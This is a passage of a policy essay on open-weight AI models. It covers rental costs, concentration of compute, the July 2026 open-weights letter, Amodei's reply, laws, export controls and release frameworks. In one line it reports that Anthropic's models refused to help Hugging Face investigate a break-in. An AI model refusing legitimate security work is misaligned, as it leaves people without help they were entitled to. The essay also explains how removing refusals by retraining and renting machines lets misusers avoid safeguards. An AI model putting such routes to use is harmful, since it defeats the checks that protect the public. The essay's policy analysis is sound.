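Somebody who wants K3 for a single harmful task doesn't need to own the hardware. Another Vast.ai article, *Kimi K3*, says customers can rent it on demand and pay only for what they use. Eight B300s can give one user 50 tokens a second or more. At 50 tokens a second, a task of 120,000 output tokens takes 40 minutes and costs $16 in rent, plus a few dollars for the time the model takes to load. A thousand such tasks, run one after another, would take four weeks and cost about $16,000.

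Less capable hardware would be enough for many purposes. If someone stored GLM-5.3 at half a byte per weight, two B300s could hold it, at a rent of $6 an hour. Someone who wants to misuse the model may also want a version that refuses nothing. Making one requires retraining, which takes more computing than running the model, but only one person has to do it because everyone else can download the result.

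A criminal gang can easily afford these sums. For a biological attack, the laboratory would cost far more than the computing. In the earlier example of ten million users, the risk fell steeply when only 10,000 had enough hardware, but that figure assumed people had to own the machines. Nearly anyone with a payment card and some technical skill can rent enough hardware.

This conclusion applies to models about as large as K3. If one copy of an AGI needed a thousand chips, renting them at retail prices would cost $3,000 an hour, and few providers would rent out that many without asking questions. If it ran on eight chips, hardware would be as weak a barrier to misuse as it is for K3.

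### Ten thousand copies

Running enough AI systems to do the work of a large organisation would cost far more. Lambda's 16 chips handled 32 requests at once, or two per chip, each at about nine tokens a second. At that rate, 10,000 copies of K3 working at the same time would need 5,000 chips, which would cost about $131 million a year to rent at $3 an hour each. Better software could lower this figure a lot, but it would do so for everyone.

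A company with $1 million a year could rent 38 chips and keep 76 copies of a model like K3 working. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents correspond to roughly 700,000 Blackwell chips such as the B200. If OpenAI used them all in the same way, it could run about 1.4 million copies, or 18,000 times as many as the smaller company. The real gap in working copies is smaller because OpenAI uses much of its computing for research and training, though it decides how much to use for each purpose.

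Suppose both organisations want to find flaws in the software that hospitals use. The smaller one can examine a few programs thoroughly, while OpenAI could examine thousands and check them again after every update. This difference would remain even if both had the same weights, whatever the licence. Open release gives many people a capable AI worker, but anyone who wants to run many such workers at once has to own or rent a data centre's worth of chips.

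### Falling prices

Hosted prices can fall quickly. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released its weights on 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model is as large as K3 but costs a third less, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Smaller models can be cheaper still. Artificial Analysis found that an average task on its main index cost $0.94 with K3, $0.32 with GLM-5.2 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Willison describes a chart that shows a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, costing about $0.028 per task, while several models with similar or lower scores, including K3 in its low-effort mode, cost ten times as much.

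If the cost of running a model fell to a tenth, the company with $1 million could run 760 copies instead of 76, but OpenAI could run 14 million instead of 1.4 million. The ratio between them would stay at 18,000 to one. It would grow if OpenAI's computing power kept quadrupling every year while the small company's budget stayed the same.

The absolute number of copies matters more for work that can be finished. A hospital that needs 100 copies to protect its network gains a great deal once it can afford them, even if a technology company has a million. An attacker who needs 100 copies also gains. In contests where more work keeps helping, such as research towards the next model, lower prices leave the owners of the most chips as far ahead as before.

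### Longer answers

Newer models can also use more computing per answer, which may cancel out lower prices per token. In the AA-Briefcase test, K3 produced almost three times as many output tokens per task as its predecessor K2.6, which used 42,000, and took 83 turns instead of 54. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for K2.6, and the output cost per task rose more than tenfold, from about $0.17 for K2.6 to $1.80 for K3. On Artificial Analysis' main index, however, K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6.

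If the best results needed a hundred times as many tokens, the single task on the rented machine would cost $1,600 and take almost three days. This would deter some casual users, but a criminal gang could still pay. Someone running 10,000 copies would complete only a hundredth as many tasks, and would need half a million chips to match the earlier pace. More computing per answer therefore gives large owners a greater advantage but does little to protect anyone from a single determined attacker.

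Some attacks also require many copies of a model. An attack like the Hugging Face break-in, which used hundreds of agents, would cost an outsider much more than $16. If the most dangerous uses of AI need that many copies, hardware will be a better barrier to misuse than the price of one task suggests.

### Hosts that can refuse

A company that hosts K3 and sells access by the token can screen requests and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model can, but the weights don't require it to. A company that rents out a whole machine usually sees much less, because the customer runs the software. The rental company knows who is paying and can switch the machine off, but it would have trouble telling a hospital's security test from an attack on the hospital.

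One long task on K3 costs $16 on a rented machine, while a host charges $1.80 for the output, plus the cost of input. Strict filters at every host would stop careless people and leave a record of others, but a determined attacker could avoid them cheaply by renting a machine. Checks on rental companies' customers would be harder to avoid, although an attacker could use a stolen account or a provider in another country.

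Protections in a model's weights don't depend on who runs the model. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the protection. The reduction is modest, and no outsider has confirmed it. The original K3 also remains available.

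Hosts can also turn away legitimate customers. Open weights give small users some protection against this, because a user refused by one of K3's hosts can move to another, whereas a closed model is available only from its developer or the developer's partners. But a customer who needs 5,000 chips at short notice has far fewer alternatives, because a few companies own or have already rented so much of the supply. If those companies refused, the customer could do little with a free copy of the weights.

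## Rules, public positions and the interests behind them

Several companies that sell or rent out this hardware have taken a public position on open models. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter doesn't mention China, but news had come out four days earlier that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

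### What the July letter asks for

The signatories want policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want distillation treated as an ordinary technique, with narrower laws against unlawful copying from closed models.

Advocates of open weights concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure. They also compare open weights to open-source software, in which outsiders find and fix flaws. The comparison only partly works, because nobody can yet find a dangerous tendency by reading a model's weights the way a programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code.

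Press reports give different numbers of signatories because more kept joining. PPC Land counted 77, Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* nearly 150, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 as of 3 August. At the launch, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google later signed, as did Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic is not on Microsoft's list.

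Most of the signatories have an obvious business reason to support open models.

| Signatories | How open models help their business |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Dell | Organisations that run their own models need chips and servers |
| Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | They can rent out machines to run models that somebody else paid to develop |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI | They sell access to open models |
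| Meta | Free models weaken competitors that live by selling access |
| Replit, Perplexity | They can build products on cheaper models and bargain harder with closed suppliers |

OpenAI's interest is harder to work out. It sells closed models and has accused DeepSeek of distilling them in breach of its terms, as Hindustan Times reports. Signing the letter was consistent with this, since the letter condemns unlawful copying. The Decoder reports claims that OpenAI kept lobbying against open weights after signing. If those claims are true, its signature is weak evidence of what it wants.

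### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. He says open weights hardly matter to this worry, because the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret for its army and police. His second concern is the misuse of published models.

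Besides mandatory safety tests for all highly capable models, he wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against industrial-scale distillation. He expects chip controls to help with both worries, because they would also slow the training of open models outside the reach of American law. He agrees with the letter that open weights give customers more control and can strengthen competition, but not that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His main counterexample is biology.

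All three measures could benefit Anthropic. Chip controls would slow the Chinese companies that offer cheaper models, and action against distillation would make Anthropic's own models harder to copy. Testing costs would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million test would take about 5% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but only about 0.01% of what OpenAI was earning annually by August 2026. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, but the exemption wouldn't help a small company whose model is capable enough to need testing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible. It adds that restrictions may favour large companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities.

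There is also evidence that Amodei's position is not purely commercial. He rejects a ban on Chinese open models, even though it would protect Anthropic from some of its cheapest competitors, and the tests he wants would apply to Anthropic too. According to The Decoder, his warnings about Anthropic's models helped prompt a government order against them in June.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

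Amodei's argument for mandatory tests depends on how long vaccines take to develop and whether a model can help somebody weaponise a virus. Neither would change even if he wanted the tests only to burden his rivals.

A company's commercial interest in a claim does not show that the claim is false. Nvidia profits if people believe that open release makes the world safer, and Anthropic may profit if people believe that it doesn't, but one of those beliefs must be true.

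Interests matter more when people have to trust someone's report of a result, as with Anthropic's internal test of GLM-5.3. They can also influence which facts people mention. The July letter discusses cyberattacks, where its argument about defenders is strongest, but leaves out biology. Amodei's reply doesn't mention that Anthropic's models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in earlier that month.

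An argument can also support a policy that the person making it doesn't want. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that he misunderstands how markets create value. But if Ball is right, anyone who thinks companies are developing AI too fast has a new reason to favour open weights.

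### What investors, users and experts believe

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices may reveal beliefs that public statements hide. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) measured how long-term interest rates on US government bonds changed from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 47 model releases (23 open and 24 closed) between late 2022 and 2025. Rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. Model performance did not explain the difference, and Chinese open releases had much the same effect as other open releases.

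In economic theory, long-term interest rates rise when people see less point in saving. This could happen because they expect AI to make everyone rich, or because they expect it to kill everyone. A rise after open releases could therefore reflect either expectation. It could also have another cause, such as companies borrowing to buy hardware to run open models themselves.

There were few releases, and other news might have moved the rates on those dates. The rise around open releases was sometimes hard to tell from the general trend, so the contrast between the two kinds of release is better supported than the rise itself. Björkegren left out Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models matter most to the 2026 debate. He discloses an advisory post at a Microsoft institute, but the bond prices are public, so anyone can repeat his calculations.

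People who run open models say more directly what they want from them. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and closely read 134 posts and their comments. One researcher did all the coding and discussed it with the others.

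The users disagreed about the word "open". Some insisted on published code and data, or on strict software-licence standards, while others accepted any release they could use. Users valued privacy, the freedom to experiment, and a model that no company could change or withdraw. Some also wanted to get round what they saw as censorship. The difficulty of the software put people off, as did the better performance of closed models in some areas, such as handling many languages.

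These findings support the argument that open weights protect users from depending on a supplier. They also show that people other than criminals want refusals removed. However, the forum attracts enthusiasts, and the sample ends before the release of the open models that worry governments most.

There is little evidence about what experts think of open release. Björkegren cites a YouCongress poll that asked AI experts whether to ban future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". He reports that they were split but gives no figures. Nearly any chemistry textbook "can be used" in this way, so an expert who voted against the ban may have been rejecting a vague standard.

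### Laws on releases and on company conduct

The European Union's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two requirements do not apply if they release the model under a free and open-source licence.

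They lose this exemption if the model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether it is open or closed. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is just under the threshold if Epoch AI's estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ is right. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may need to do so more often as training becomes more efficient and models trained with fewer calculations gain dangerous abilities.

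The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission. This would seem to rule out Kimi K3, whose licence requires large hosting companies to do so. The MIT licence that Z.ai uses would qualify. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but the order would not affect existing copies.

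California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

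These laws address the profit claim most directly, because a company that quietly shortened its tests to beat a rival could be breaking its own published framework. But SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The reports on internal use are more useful against a secret AGI project, since the public may not know the model exists.

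The thresholds exclude some of the open models discussed earlier. Epoch estimates that V4-Pro used about a tenth of the computing needed to fall under California's law, and Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the threshold for the main duties. The laws therefore do much more to supervise large American companies than to prevent a smaller developer from publishing a dangerous model.

### How Washington uses export controls

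The US government's toughest known action against any AI model in 2026 targeted two closed American models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic in an unpublished letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed restricted to approved American institutions. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

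The order showed that a government can quickly stop access to a closed model, for good or bad reasons. President Macron of France warned that the American companies would also suffer if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. For a foreign hospital or ministry, a downloaded Chinese model has the advantage that Washington can't shut it down.

Washington treats Chinese open models differently. CAISI tests them and publishes the results. In July, officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for distillation, according to an article in Tech Policy Press, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. As far as is publicly known, none of this has led to a general ban on American businesses using the models.

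Export controls are a poor tool against weights that are already public. According to another Tech Policy Press article, open models have avoided export licensing because nobody can contain them after publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because few companies can make advanced accelerators.

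In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". For one chip, this measure is its speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

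At the efficiency assumed earlier for Grok 4, 760 H100s would need about eight months to repeat V4-Pro's training run. A company limited to that many could train a strong model but would struggle to also run the experiments it needed. The 16 B200s that can run Kimi K3 come to only about a twentieth of the limit. The rule could slow the Chinese companies that make open models, but it would do little to stop people using existing models, and it doesn't apply to a criminal in Europe.

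Nvidia has an interest in looser chip rules as well as in open models. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang had promoted the July letter and praised Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) observed that this put him closer to Beijing's position than to that of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had warned Washington about strong Chinese models. Critics of chip controls also argue that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, an argument that doesn't depend on Nvidia's profits.

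The American government could also restrict exports of American open models. An article in Just Security argues that developers would then have to check who was downloading their models, which would end open access without preventing misuse inside the United States. A second article there argues that shutting down American open development would only move the rest of the world to Chinese models.

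China may not supply open models forever. In July, Chinese officials reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on sending model weights abroad. By October there was a formal proposal for new export controls. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. If it did, companies that use Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington would keep their existing copies but might never get better ones.

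### Between a ban and a free release

Several proposals would let developers publish some models and hold others back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) covers such options. The Tech Policy Press article on Chinese models opposes both banning open models and exempting them from duties to reduce risk. The most detailed plan is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote in November with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

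Under the framework, developers judge a release by where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after a well-funded attacker retrained it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model in the *green zone* is safe enough to publish in full, even if somebody alters it. In the *yellow zone*, the developer should release the model in stages or restrict who gets access. In the *red zone*, the developer should suspend the release.

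An open model should enter a stricter zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or ban them. Testing should be toughest for open models that surpass the best closed models and lightest for those well behind them. This would spare most small developers from heavy testing, but a model doesn't become harmless when closed models overtake it. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review whether the accumulated risk has changed over time.

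The framework covers accidents as well as misuse. A company that retrains an open model for a harmless purpose, such as customer service, can accidentally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Under European rules, a company that substantially changes a model can become responsible for the new version. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

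The framework leaves out the risk of losing control of an AI, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. That is a gap in a framework for advanced models, because nobody could switch off every copy of an openly released AGI that misbehaved.

Z.ai also has an interest in the result, since a developer largely decides for itself which zone its model belongs in. The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example, but it also says that once weights are public, the remaining risk depends largely on how well the model's safety training survives retraining. Anthropic's researchers had found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to remove.

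A developer could instead give the weights only to approved users. Meta tried this with the first LLaMA in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and somebody leaked them a week later. If vetted users reach the model through the developer's own service, they have no weights to leak, but the developer can end their access.

Mandatory testing before release would require somebody with the authority to stop a dangerous model. Amodei says the tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because that is in its interest too. In the United States, a rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights could also face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system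 should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, takes no general position for or against open release. Tse and colleagues cite its conclusion that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk of publishing weights. The report does not recommend particular policies, so governments still have to decide how much extra risk is acceptable.

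The measures reduce different harms, and each gives somebody more power.

| Measure | Harm it mainly reduces | Whose power it increases |
|---|---|---|
| No new limits on open release, as the July letter asks | Misuse by those in control; dependence on a few suppliers | Chip sellers, cloud companies and users with their own hardware |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Misuse by many users; accidents | The European Commission |
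| California's and New York's laws | Accidents; misuse by those in control | State officials, and employees who report dangers |
| Chip export controls | Domination by the governments they target | The US government and American developers |
| Action against distillation | Authoritarian governments catching up | Developers of closed models |
| Mandatory tests before release | Misuse by many users; accidents | The testers, and companies that can afford delays |
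| Staged release | Misuse by many users, for a short time | The developer and its chosen partners |
| Access for vetted users | Misuse by many users | Whoever does the vetting |

People who mainly fear misuse by many users have to trust whoever decides which models to release or which users to approve. A testing body that sold no models and owned no chips could make that decision instead of a company that competes with the applicant, and it would have less reason to favour anyone. Public money could pay for small developers' tests. The body would still need the cooperation of governments that want their own companies to win.
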